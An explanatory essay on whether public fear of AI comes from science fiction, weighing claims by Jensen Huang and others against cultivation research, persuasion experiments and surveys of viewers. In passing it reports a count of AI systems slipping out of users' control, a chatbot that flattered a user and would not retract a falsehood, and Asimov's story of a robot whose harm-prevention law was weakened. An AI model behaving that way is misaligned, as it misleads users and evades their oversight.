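# Do public fears of AI come from science fiction, and would it matter if they did?

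## What the claim says, who makes it and what would test it

Many people fear artificial intelligence (AI), and a common explanation is that they learned the fear from science fiction. On this account, people who worry that AI will escape human control or kill everyone have little or no evidence about real systems and are repeating the plot of a film such as *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Executives, columnists and policy analysts offer this explanation, usually while arguing against regulation. Some scientists do too, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who wrote an essay telling readers not to fear the Terminator. The explanation combines a psychological claim about where a belief comes from with a philosophical claim about whether a belief from that source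 deserves any weight, and a person could accept either claim and reject the other.

### Jensen Huang's "science fiction"

The most prominent advocate in 2026 has been Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips AI developers depend on to train their models. In January, on the podcast *No Priors*, Huang complained that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative" (a "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe). He said that many of us grew up enjoying science fiction, but that it does not help people, the industry or governments, and that doomer messages lead to policy. Landymore reported in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI* that Huang also said the critics say a lot of very sensible things.

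In the July interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, Huang asked policymakers not to act on a picture of the future that is "just not true" and "science fiction". He called it "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs.

Most of this is not a claim about films. Calling a warning science fiction can simply mean that the speaker thinks it far-fetched, which leaves open why anyone believes it. Huang's clearest statement about causes came in May, in a conversation transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). Huang's greatest concern there was that "we" would go on telling Americans "these science fiction stories" until people were too afraid of AI to use it. "We" here means the AI industry, so the storytellers are executives and researchers, not Hollywood. If their stories cause the fear, a survey of what people watch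 will not detect it.

In September Huang added two more causes. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports his view that the chance of an AI doomsday is 0%, and that AI leaders who warn of one must have ulterior reasons. At the All-In Summit the same month, he attributed the predictions to fear of the unknown, according to *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”* (龙, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site. Films, self-interested rivals and fear of the unknown could all contribute, but the more of the fear that comes from the other two, the less can be attributed to films.

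At the summit Huang also listed forecasts that had failed, such as the one that AI would replace radiologists within five years. These failures are evidence about whether such warnings tend to come true, and that evidence is equally strong whether or not the fears come from science fiction.

### Earlier versions

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation of new technology, argued in a 2022 essay that gloomy films and series strongly shape what the public and politicians think about AI. The essay first ran in the magazine *Discourse*, and the Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi* (2022) reprints it in full. Thierer named sixteen examples, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *Westworld*. Thierer called their plots "not representative of reality" but held that they build support for precautionary regulation, meaning rules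 that presume an invention is harmful until someone proves it safe. Thierer did not object to all regulation, and wanted attention to go to more ordinary problems such as the safety of drones and the accuracy of medical algorithms.

Thierer's evidence that the films shape opinion consisted of the films themselves, some alarming headlines, and an observation by the business professor John Jordan that no other technology has had so much fictional treatment before it went on sale. The essay, which is the claim's fullest policy statement, contains no survey or experiment. For the gap between plot and reality, Thierer relied on experts who thought that machines with human-level abilities were a long way off, if they were coming at all. Huang, the claim's best-known advocate, no longer shares that view. When the hosts of the All-In Summit asked him whether artificial general intelligence, meaning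 AI with roughly the range of human abilities, had arrived, he said he thought so, 龙 reported, though he went on to define it by narrow skills such as driving.

A shorter version of the claim circulates as a joke. In the spring of 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that the "AI safety" community seemed to consist of people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Green was mocking specialists, but the joke has since spread to the general public. The political scientist Drezner replied in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people judge an unfamiliar danger by whatever examples come to mind. History has few examples of a new technology ending the world, Drezner argued, so experts and citizens alike turn to fictional ones. One of Drezner's cases was the investor Ian Hogarth, who warned about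 AI in the *Financial Times* by comparing it to risky virus research and to *Jurassic Park*. Drezner was surprised only that people don't mention the Terminator more often. Drezner's reply doesn't imply that Hogarth was wrong, or that *Jurassic Park* was what worried him.

The best-known early version of the claim is the "Frankenstein complex", a phrase coined by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Modern writers use it to diagnose the public, but Asimov's own text gives them less support. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) recalled growing tired in the 1930s of a stock plot in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". His robots would be engineered products with safeguards, just as knives have hilts and pressure cookers have safety valves. In some of the early stories, people with a Frankenstein complex persecute a harmless machine because they insist it is deadly.

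So far this fits the modern claim, but Asimov did not think fiction had started the fear. He thought Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) succeeded partly because it restated a much older fear of dangerous knowledge, and that the evil scientists of 1920s magazines owed a good deal to the poison gas of the First World War. Stories then fed the fear. According to Aberystwyth University's page on Asimov, he credited *Frankenstein* with an enormous influence on the popular imagination. He later allowed for a cause unrelated to stories as well. In a 1981 passage that the university quotes, he wrote that a machine becomes more frightening as people have less control over it, and that they can feel this fear in advance.

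In the fiction, the phrase is a put-down, but the fear it describes is inferred from a known fault in a safeguard. In "Little Lost Robot", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the makers of a batch of robots have secretly weakened the built-in law against letting humans come to harm. One of these robots is hiding among sixty-two normal ones, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy all sixty-three. A colleague teases her about "this Frankenstein Complex", but admits in the same sentence that it has "a certain justification", which is why the law exists. Calvin later works out that an altered robot could kill someone by dropping a heavy weight above them, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then deciding not to.

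A character blames fiction outright in Eando Binder's 1939 story "I, Robot", whose title Asimov's publisher later reused. Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) describes Binder's series, in which the robot Adam Link comes across a copy of *Frankenstein* and finally understands why people treat him as a monster.

### Images, causes and reasons

These writers run together three claims that need separating.

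One version of the claim is that fiction supplies the images people use when they talk about AI. This is hard to dispute. The word "robot" comes from a play, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers exterminate humanity. But people can pick up an image after they become afraid. For example, a report from a British research group counts 1,664 real cases in 2026 of AI systems slipping out of their users' control. That count prompted the columnist Steven Greenhut to write, in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), that the report reads like the scene in *Terminator* just before Skynet wakes up.

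Another claim is that fiction causes the fear, meaning that people would be less afraid, or not afraid at all, if they had never encountered the stories and everything else were the same. Anyone who makes this claim should also say how much less afraid people would be. Fiction might account for nearly all of the fear, or it might add a little to a fear that news reports and experience would have produced anyway. A resemblance between the fears and the stories does not show which came first. *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, a 2020 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, pointed to Frankenstein, the golem (a clay servant of Jewish legend that turns on its maker) and zombies, and concluded that fear of AI comes from the human mind and not from AI. If so, the stories and the fear have a common cause, and people would still be afraid if Hollywood stopped making the films.

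The further claim that the fear is unfounded depends on what AI systems can do and are likely to do, and on what the frightened person knows about this. A history of the Terminator films contains none of that information. "Unfounded" can mean mistaken, because the danger does not exist, or unjustified, because the person has no good reason for the fear. An unjustified fear can still be correct. For example, someone who believes there is a gas leak because of a dream should not be confident about it, but there may be a leak.

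### The argument in full

With those claims apart, the argument that moves from films to policy looks like this:

1. Fiction causes the public's fear of AI.
2. Fiction does not track the facts about AI. Writers would have told much the same stories whether or not AI was going to be dangerous.
3. If a source that does not track the facts causes a belief, the belief is unjustified.
4. Policymakers should discount unjustified beliefs.

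It follows that policymakers should discount the public's fear of AI.

Thierer asserts premises 1 and 2 and relies on something like premise 4, but never states premise 3. Huang says the most about premise 4. The most complete recent version of the argument is *Skynet on the Brain*, in which the blogger djhdcj argues from Asimov through the Terminator films to overregulation. djhdcj then concedes that a fear's origin does not prove it wrong, and that several serious researchers argue for substantial risk on grounds unrelated to films. By the end, djhdcj defends a more modest claim, that imagery borrowed from fiction distorts which risks people attend to.

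The argument works only if each premise is fairly strong. If fiction contributes only a fifth of the fear, premise 1 is true in a sense, but the other four fifths have other causes, and premises 2 and 3 don't apply to those. Premise 2 requires that films' plots don't depend on the real danger, not just that films get details wrong. The best support for this in Thierer's essay is a remark by the science writer Matt Ridley that pessimism has always been big box office. If audiences pay to see catastrophes, studios will make films about them regardless of what engineers are building.

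Premise 3 raises a philosophical question. Philosophers call an account of this kind a debunking explanation, and they disagree about when one succeeds and when it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false only by where it came from.

Premise 4 supports less than the people who use it suppose. A government that ignored public opinion would still have to decide how to respond to warnings from AI companies and computer scientists, which are the warnings Huang was complaining about. Not every opponent of regulation needs the argument, either. Greenhut's main objection to AI laws is that legislatures can barely modernise the computers at the motor vehicle department, and that objection doesn't depend on where public fears come from.

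People who say they are worried about AI may fear extinction or a permanent loss of human control, the loss of their job, or nothing very definite. Premise 1 looks most plausible for extinction, because that is what happens, or nearly happens, in the films people usually cite. It looks weaker for jobs. *R.U.R.* does begin with machines that replace workers, but a person who expects AI to take half of entry-level office jobs has probably heard about the forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which Landymore mentions and Huang disputes. General unease can come from personal experience. Greenhut describes growing uncomfortable with a chatbot that praised his patience, turned harsh when he asked it to stop flattering him, and would not retract a false statement about a book even after he said he had written it. Huang's July interview groups extinction and unemployment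 together, but the evidence for a link with fiction could easily be good for one and poor for the other.

### Four predictions

Premise 1 is the part of the argument that surveys and experiments can check. If fiction causes the fear, and causes a good deal of it, we should expect the following:

1. People who watch or read more science fiction are more afraid of AI.
2. Showing people a frightening film about AI makes them more afraid.
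3. The fears people describe in their own words resemble the plots of films.
4. Fear rises when films come out, rather than when something happens in the world.

The evidence sections test these in turn. None of them is decisive alone, and it helps to know in advance how each could mislead.

A link between viewing and fear could appear even if films had no effect, because people choose what they watch. Those who already find machines sinister may seek out films about sinister machines, as we would expect if the *Los Angeles Times* article is right. The opposite bias is also possible, since people who love technology often love science fiction. Thierer, for example, counts *2001* and *Blade Runner* among his five favourite films, and they have not left him afraid.

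Experiments avoid the problem that people choose what they watch, because the researcher decides at random who sees the film. But an hour in a laboratory is a poor substitute for thirty years of films, so a small effect would not rule out a large one built up over decades. Nor would a large jump in fear right after the film show a lasting effect, since it may be gone by the following week.

If people's fears of AI resemble film plots, that is weak evidence that the fears came from films, because people who borrow Skynet as a convenient image will sound like people who got their fear from it. A lack of resemblance is rather stronger evidence against the claim. If most people, asked an open question, talk about wages, fraud and their children's homework, then The Terminator contributes little to their fears.

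Timing alone may not show whether the fear came from films. *The Terminator* and its first sequel date from 1984 and 1991, long before most people had used an AI system. *Skynet on the Brain*, by djhdcj, suggests that films planted the fear decades ago and that chatbots set it off once they became good enough. If so, premise 1 could hold even if fear rose with recent events in AI. This explanation also predicts that when a new AI system arrives, fear should rise faster among people who grew up on the films than among people who never saw them.

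## How a film or novel could change beliefs about a real danger

Filmgoers know that Skynet is fictional, so if films cause fear of AI, they must change beliefs about the real world despite that knowledge. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, mostly in work on crime, illness and war. The proposals differ on how much fiction it takes to change beliefs and which beliefs would change.

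### Years of television

Crime is at least ten times as common in prime-time television programmes as in real life, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed from the 1970s, holds that someone who watches every evening, and so sees thousands of these crimes, slowly comes to assume that the real world is like the one on screen. The theory doesn't require viewers to remember where they got the impression.

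To test this, researchers ask people how much television they watch and then ask about the real world without mentioning television. A First Look, the companion website to a communication textbook, reports a typical result in which heavy viewers thought about 5% of society was involved in law enforcement and light viewers thought about 1%. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, an outlook Gerbner called "mean world syndrome".

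Gerbner focused on total viewing because he thought most programmes carried much the same messages. Later researchers objected that a person who watches only cookery programmes sees very few murders, and proposed a genre-specific version of his theory, in which beliefs depend on the kind of programme a person prefers. The claim that science fiction causes fears of AI depends on this second version, because hostile computers appear mainly in science fiction.

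The effects are small. *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* (Morgan and Shanahan) pooled twenty years of findings and found an average correlation of 0.09 between watching television and holding the beliefs it is expected to encourage. Across 406 separate samples, from the 1970s to recent years, the average is 0.107, and it has stayed about the same even as television has changed. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found a correlation of 0.123 for social media.

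A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.1, differences in viewing account for about 1% of the differences in belief. Suppose half of a population watches a lot of television and half of the population is afraid of crime. If the two were unrelated, 50% of the heavy viewers would be afraid. With a correlation of 0.1, 55% of the heavy viewers and 45% of the light viewers would be afraid. If you guessed who was afraid from viewing habits alone, you would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

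Even that small figure may overstate television's effect. People in a rough neighbourhood, for example, have good reason both to fear crime and to stay in and watch television.

The figure could also be too low, because it comes from comparing heavy and light viewers who live in the same culture. Plenty of people who have never seen *The Terminator* could describe its plot. If everyone has absorbed a message equally, the comparison will show no difference, however large the effect. But it would also show no difference if television had no effect at all, which makes this explanation hard to test.

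Total television viewing predicts people's beliefs better than viewing of particular genres does, which makes cultivation theory harder to apply to AI. We would expect this result if beliefs come from messages that nearly all television shares, and the danger of intelligent machines is not one of those messages.

### Absorption in a single story

Cultivation takes years, but a single story might change a person's beliefs if they become absorbed in it. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation". While the story occupies a reader's attention, feelings and mental images, the reader temporarily loses access to some of what they know about the real world. They argue with the story less, experience its events almost as if they had really happened, and become attached to the characters. Afterwards, they keep some of the beliefs the story implied.

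In Green and Brock (2000), *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. They then answered questions about violence and psychiatric patients, and about how absorbed they had been in the story. The story contains no argument that shopping centres are dangerous or that hospitals should lock patients in, but the more absorbed readers thought that stabbings were more common. On two questions with eight possible answers each, their combined score averaged 11.35, against 10.26 for the less absorbed, a difference of about one step on one of the questions. They also leaned more towards restricting patients' freedom, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

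Some of the students read a version laid out like a newspaper report, and others read one that looked like a page from a fiction magazine, with a bold notice saying that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. Whether the story was presented as fact or fiction made almost no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards. This is probably the most useful finding for people who blame films for the fear of AI, because it suggests that knowing a story is invented does little to stop it from changing beliefs.

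Comparing absorbed readers with bored ones raises the problem of self-selection again, since people who already think the world is violent might find a violent story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this by asking another 50 students for their opinions several weeks before they read the story, and found that those opinions did not predict how absorbed the students became. In a later experiment, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people agreed less with the story. Together, these results are decent evidence that absorption changes beliefs. But the main experiment measured beliefs straight after the reading, so it provides little evidence about whether a film someone saw in 1991 still affects their beliefs.

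### What comes to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something is easy to remember for another reason. In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are much easier to think of. Of the 152 people, 105 judged first place more common for most of the letters.

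Applied to AI, the argument is that when someone asks you how likely machines are to turn on us, you search your memory for cases. You find none in history, but you remember *The Terminator* at once and in detail. You then mistake the ease of remembering it for a sign that the event is likely. Drezner's reply to the *Terminator* joke relies on this process.

A 1994 experiment on carjacking by Gibson and Zillmann comes somewhat closer than the K experiment to showing that people count fictional examples when they judge real risks. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes the experiment, which compared accurate statistics about the consequences of carjackings with descriptions of individual cases. The cases left people with a distorted picture, and the distortion was worse a week later. But readers took those cases to be real news,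 whereas a person who remembers that Skynet came from a film can still set it aside.

If availability is the main mechanism, films should affect the fear of extinction most, because there are no real cases to remember. They should affect fears about jobs or fraud much less, because many people can think of a colleague or relative who has been affected. Their influence should also shrink as people have more real AI incidents to remember.

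### False facts and fading sources

Readers also pick up incidental information from stories, whether or not it is true. If a character mentions that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, for example, some readers will later give that answer in a general knowledge test. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to prevent this in three experiments. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did using simpler stories, which should have left the students more attention for spotting mistakes. Asking them to press a key each time they noticed an error reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Readers seem able to check a story for accuracy, but they don't do so unless something keeps reminding them.

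Films have the same effect. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Andrew Butler and colleagues had people study accurate history texts and watch clips from popular films on the same subjects. A week later, they tested people's memory of the texts. Where the film and text agreed, seeing the clip raised correct recall by about 50%, according to *Historical movies help students learn*, a press release from Washington University in St. Louis. Where they disagreed, people gave the film's version up to half the time. A general warning that films can be inaccurate did not prevent this, but naming the specific error beforehand largely did. Some of these people may have only forgotten which version came from the text, without believing the film's.

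These experiments tested small facts that anyone can look up, so they apply more directly to beliefs about how AI works than to whether AI will escape human control. If people learn about AI from films, we should find many who think, for example, that a computer has to become conscious before it can be dangerous, as Skynet does. The results also suggest that a general warning, such as telling someone they have seen *The Terminator* too many times, doesn't work, but that explaining what the film gets wrong might.

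Most persuasion wears off, but Appel and Richter's experiment suggests that persuasion by fiction can grow over time. They gave 58 people a story about a kidnapping in which the characters make sixteen remarks about the real world, half of them false (that exercise weakens the heart, for example). Another 23 people read an unrelated story for comparison. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements on these topics straight away, and the other half two weeks later. The false remarks moved ratings away from the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale at first and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Readers also seemed less sure of their answers just after reading a false remark, but two weeks later their confidence was about normal.

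Appel and Richter suggest that we remember what a story told us for longer than we remember that it was fiction. Knowing that the source is fiction weakens the belief at first, but the belief strengthens as we forget the source. If they are right, a film from 1984 could influence its viewers' beliefs more now than it did just after they saw it. However, Appel and Richter did not test this explanation, and the growth they found in a story's influence rests on a comparison between two groups of 29 people.

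Later research has not found that the advantage of stories grows much over time. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that compared a story with a plain factual message, such as a brochure, and followed people for up to six months. The story's advantage was small, at 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) at first and 0.16 later, and the increase was not reliable. Stories had an advantage in changing attitudes and intentions, but they were not reliably better than factual messages at changing beliefs about what is true.

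This finding doesn't refute Appel and Richter, because the effects of stories and brochures could have faded or grown at the same rate. Nearly all of the 14 experiments were also about health, and some of the stories in them were true. But the finding doesn't support the idea that fiction has a special power over belief that grows over the years.

### *The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow*

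The stories used in laboratory experiments are short, and few people care much about their topics. Two disaster films are more like the case of AI, because each showed a mass audience a catastrophe that many people already feared.

ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over. Supporters of nuclear deterrence expected the same and were furious. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria".

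*The Day After* caused neither the expected conversions nor the expected hysteria. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. They found that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or weapons. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose policies the film's critics had been trying to protect. Overpeck reports that hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet, and a poll in *Time* found that people thought nuclear war less likely after watching.

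Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls had asked the wrong questions. They surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking the same people about feelings and expectations as well as policy. They found substantial changes. After the broadcast, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less wish to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. But they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

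Many of these changes appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the enormous publicity around it, although other events in a tense month of the Cold War could have contributed. If publicity was the cause, a film can affect people who never watch it, and surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers, including surveys about AI, will miss part of a film's influence.

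The film also aired after fear of nuclear war had become widespread. In a poll from late 1981, three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, and by 1982 as many as eight in ten supported a freeze, so neither figure had much room to rise. Powell notes in a master's thesis that expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film aired. Someone looking back at 1983 could easily think that the film came before the fear. Overpeck concludes that the nuclear debate shaped *The Day After* and the response to it, and that the film did not change the terms of the debate.

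There is little evidence on how long any of this lasted. Six months later the *New York Times* interviewed some high-school students. One planned to vote on the nuclear issue and thought the film had something to do with it. Another called the film a flop that his friends had soon stopped discussing. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed", but Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

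In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. A few weeks after the film's release, the researcher Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed about 530 American adults and found that people who had seen it were more likely to be concerned about global warming, by roughly ten percentage points. Some of that gap may have existed before they saw the film, since people who worry about the climate have more reason to see a film about it.

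In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues avoided part of that problem by surveying cinema audiences before and after the film. Viewers became more concerned about climate change, but they thought extreme events caused by it were *less* likely than they had before. One possible reason is that the film made such events seem like something that happens in films. Later discussion groups suggested that the extra concern was short-lived.

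So a disaster film can make people more worried about a danger without making them think it more likely. This matters for the claim that fears of AI come from science fiction, because "fear" can mean either worry or a belief that the danger is likely. A film might make people uneasy about AI without raising their estimate of the chance that it kills everyone, and might even lower it.

Both dangers were real. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads aimed at each other in 1983, and the climate was warming in 2004, though no change in ocean currents was about to freeze New York in a week. Much of the climate film's physics was wrong, but viewers who became more worried about the climate after seeing it had moved towards a correct belief.

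### Friendly machines

All of these mechanisms can also work for stories that aren't frightening. If they explain the fear of AI, fiction should also produce goodwill towards AI, since science fiction has plenty of likeable machines, from R2-D2 to WALL-E.

Cultivation predicts that beliefs will follow the overall balance of what a person watches. Someone who grew up on *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which the android Data is a loyal officer, should expect AI to behave better than someone who grew up on *Westworld* would. A list of gloomy titles like Thierer's doesn't show whether the overall balance is negative, and some surveys find that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to AI. Availability predicts that a helpful machine will make a good outcome easier to imagine if it is as memorable as the killer machines. That may be difficult, since a machine that does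 its job without incident provides little material for a plot.

People probably pick up reassuring errors from fiction as readily as alarming ones. A reader of Asimov might come to believe that engineers know how to build a law against harming humans into a robot. If Appel and Richter are right about memory, the idea could become more convincing once the reader forgets that it came from a short story.

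Transportation gives the most definite prediction, because it works partly through attachment to characters. Green and Brock's more absorbed readers rated the murdered girl more favourably than the less absorbed readers did, at 48 against 43 on a 60-point scale. Viewers who become absorbed in a film with a sympathetic machine should grow fond of the machine, and perhaps of AI in general. In *Terminator 2*, the hero is a Terminator who protects a boy from another machine, sent by Skynet to kill him. An absorbed viewer should come out attached to one machine and afraid of the other, and the theory doesn't predict which one the viewer will think of when a pollster asks about AI.

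## Surveys of science fiction viewing and attitudes to AI

If science fiction makes people afraid of AI, those who watch a lot of it should be more afraid than those who watch little. Researchers have checked this in two large surveys of Americans, with different results. In the 2015 survey, people who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of robots and AI. In the 2020 survey, people who watched more were no more opposed to AI than anyone else, and in the raw figures they were more supportive of it.

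### The Chapman survey

The best survey evidence for the claim comes from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, which covers topics from crime to natural disasters. In May 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT, 1,541 adults completed it. They belonged to a panel that a research company had recruited at random from the general population, so their answers are a fair guide to what Americans thought at the time.

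Respondents rated their fear of four things from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid): robots that decide and act for themselves, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. Someone who feared one of these usually feared the others too, so the researchers averaged the four ratings into a single score. They classed 44% of people as not afraid, 30% as slightly afraid, 16.5% as afraid and 9.5% as very afraid, which puts 26% of the public in the top two groups.

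Respondents also said how often they watched science fiction, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (very often). Those who watched more were slightly more afraid on average, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, education, income and employment. The correlation was only 0.06, weaker even than the 0.1 or so that cultivation researchers usually find for television. Viewing accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in fear between people.

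A link of this size can explain only a little of the public's fear of AI. Suppose that half of the public are heavy viewers and half are light viewers, and that 30% of the heavy viewers and 22% of the light viewers are afraid of AI. Overall, 26% of the public would be afraid, as in the Chapman survey. If the heavy viewers became no more afraid than the light viewers, the total would fall to 22%. Heavy viewing would therefore account for at most 4 of the 26 points, or about 15% of the fear, and for less if some of the heavy viewers were more fearful to begin with. The real gap is narrower than in this example. A correlation of 0.06 corresponds to roughly 29% against 23%, so heavy viewing could explain fewer than 3 of the 26 points.

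Several other answers predicted fear of AI much better than viewing did. Fear of AI had a correlation of 0.25 with fear of loneliness, 0.23 with fear of becoming unemployed and 0.36 with fear of drones. The researchers suggested that people who fear loneliness may worry that robots will replace human company. A simpler explanation is that some people are more anxious than others, or more willing to tell a pollster that they are afraid. People who had stopped at high school also averaged higher on the fear scale (2.06) than those with at least a bachelor's degree (1.75).

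The question about viewing grouped science fiction with fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so a person who watched every vampire series but had never seen a film about AI would count as a heavy viewer. This grouping could hide a stronger link between fear and films about AI. It could also produce a link that has nothing to do with AI, if people who watch a lot of horror are more fearful in general.

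The fear score has a similar problem. None of its four items covers extinction or a permanent loss of human control, the fears that *The Terminator* is supposed to have caused, and one item is about jobs. Someone worried about being replaced at work could therefore get the same score as someone worried about an AI takeover.

### The 2020 panel survey

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a better question about viewing and used a better design. They ran a panel survey, questioning a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. This let them check whether science fiction viewers had changed their minds about AI more than other people had.

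The researchers measured support for AI rather than fear of it. Respondents said how much they supported or opposed developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. The researchers counted opposition to a ban as support for AI and averaged the three answers on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). Respondents also said how often they watched science fiction shows and films, choosing from four options ranging from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

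In March, each step up in viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support for AI, after the researchers adjusted for differences including education, income, politics, religion and reliance on technology. Between March and the autumn, each step up in viewing was associated with a further shift of 0.02 points towards AI. Both figures are in the opposite direction to what we would expect if the claim were true, but neither was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

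The survey's size is a lesser worry, although a survey that is too small can miss a real effect. Given the margin of error, the true shift in opinion is probably between about −0.04 and 0.08 points for each step up in viewing frequency. Even at the bottom of that range, three steps would leave the most frequent viewers only 0.12 points less supportive than the least frequent, on a scale four points long. A large average effect over those six months is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. By comparison, people who followed technology news almost every day moved about 0.3 points towards AI relative to people who seldom followed it.

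However, six months is a short time. Someone who has watched science fiction for thirty years may have formed an opinion of AI long before March 2020, and a comparison of changes after that date would miss this. The March comparison would include any effect of earlier viewing, and it showed no hostility among viewers either.

A person can also be frightened of AI and still want the government to fund research on it, perhaps to make it safer, so the two surveys don't strictly contradict each other. Viewers could be a little more afraid of AI and no less willing to see it developed, much as *The Day After Tomorrow* left British audiences more worried about climate change but less inclined to expect the disasters it showed. The Chapman survey asked the more relevant question for the claim that films cause fear, while Brewer and colleagues asked the more relevant one for the claim that films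 turn the public against AI and so lead to restrictive laws.

### Why the raw figures looked better for science fiction

The researchers' university, the University of Delaware, published simple percentages from the March interviews in *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), two years before the full analysis appeared. Among people who frequently watched science fiction, 67% thought we should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. Brewer called this "particularly fascinating", given how often the films portray AI as a menace.

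A gap of 12 percentage points is fairly large, and it is in the opposite direction from the claim that science fiction makes people fear AI. But it mostly disappears in the adjusted analysis, probably because viewers and non-viewers differ in other ways. Support for AI was higher among men, people with more education, people who relied on technology in their daily lives and, above all, people who thought that scientists should have the final say on scientific questions. If science fiction fans tend to belong to these groups, they would be keener on AI than average whatever they watched. The 67% is therefore poor evidence that science fiction makes people like AI.

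Adjusting can also remove part of the real effect of viewing. Perhaps watching *Star Trek* as a teenager leads some people to follow technology news or trust scientists, which then makes them favour AI. Science fiction would then have improved their opinion of AI, but the adjustment would hide that influence. It could hide harmful effects in the same way, so the effect of viewing may be somewhat larger than the adjusted figures suggest. Even so, neither set of figures gives much support to the idea that films have taught the public to oppose AI.

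### Viewers who talk, and viewers who follow the news

An average of zero can conceal effects that run in opposite directions for different people, and Brewer and colleagues found two such patterns.

Among people who regularly followed technology news, the most frequent science fiction viewers had a predicted support score of 2.89 in the autumn, compared with 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who never followed technology news, viewing made almost no difference (2.40 against 2.33). The researchers had expected something like this because news coverage of AI was mostly favourable at the time, and they thought it might encourage fans to take fiction's friendly machines seriously and see the murderous ones as exaggerations.

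Talking about new technology had the opposite association. Among people who regularly discussed it with family, friends or co-workers, the most frequent viewers scored 1.77 and non-viewers 2.48. Among people who never discussed it, viewers and non-viewers again scored about the same (2.65 and 2.59). Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones, and that fans who discuss technology therefore bring up examples like Skynet, which strengthens their doubts.

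This is the panel survey's best support for the claim. If it is right, films do turn some people against AI, but only when their friends also influence them. However, the researchers had not predicted the direction of this pattern. Together, the two patterns and a third, which concerned news and conversation, explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in people's final opinions, and the researchers warn against making too much of them.

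The two patterns also work against each other, since people who talk about technology every day presumably follow the news about it as well. In the researchers' model, the difference that one step of viewing makes to a person's support is

0.02 + (0.06 × news) − (0.09 × talk),

where news and talk each run from 0 (the least frequent) to 3 (nearly every day). For someone who does both nearly every day, this comes to −0.07 per step, so the most frequent viewers would end up about 0.2 points below non-viewers. That is a much smaller gap than the 0.7 points between 1.77 and 2.48. For a person with average habits (1.6 for news and about 1.15 for talk), the two patterns almost exactly cancel, at 0.01 per step. The large drop applies to people who often talk about technology but hardly ever read about it, and there can't be very many of them.

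### What AI brought to mind

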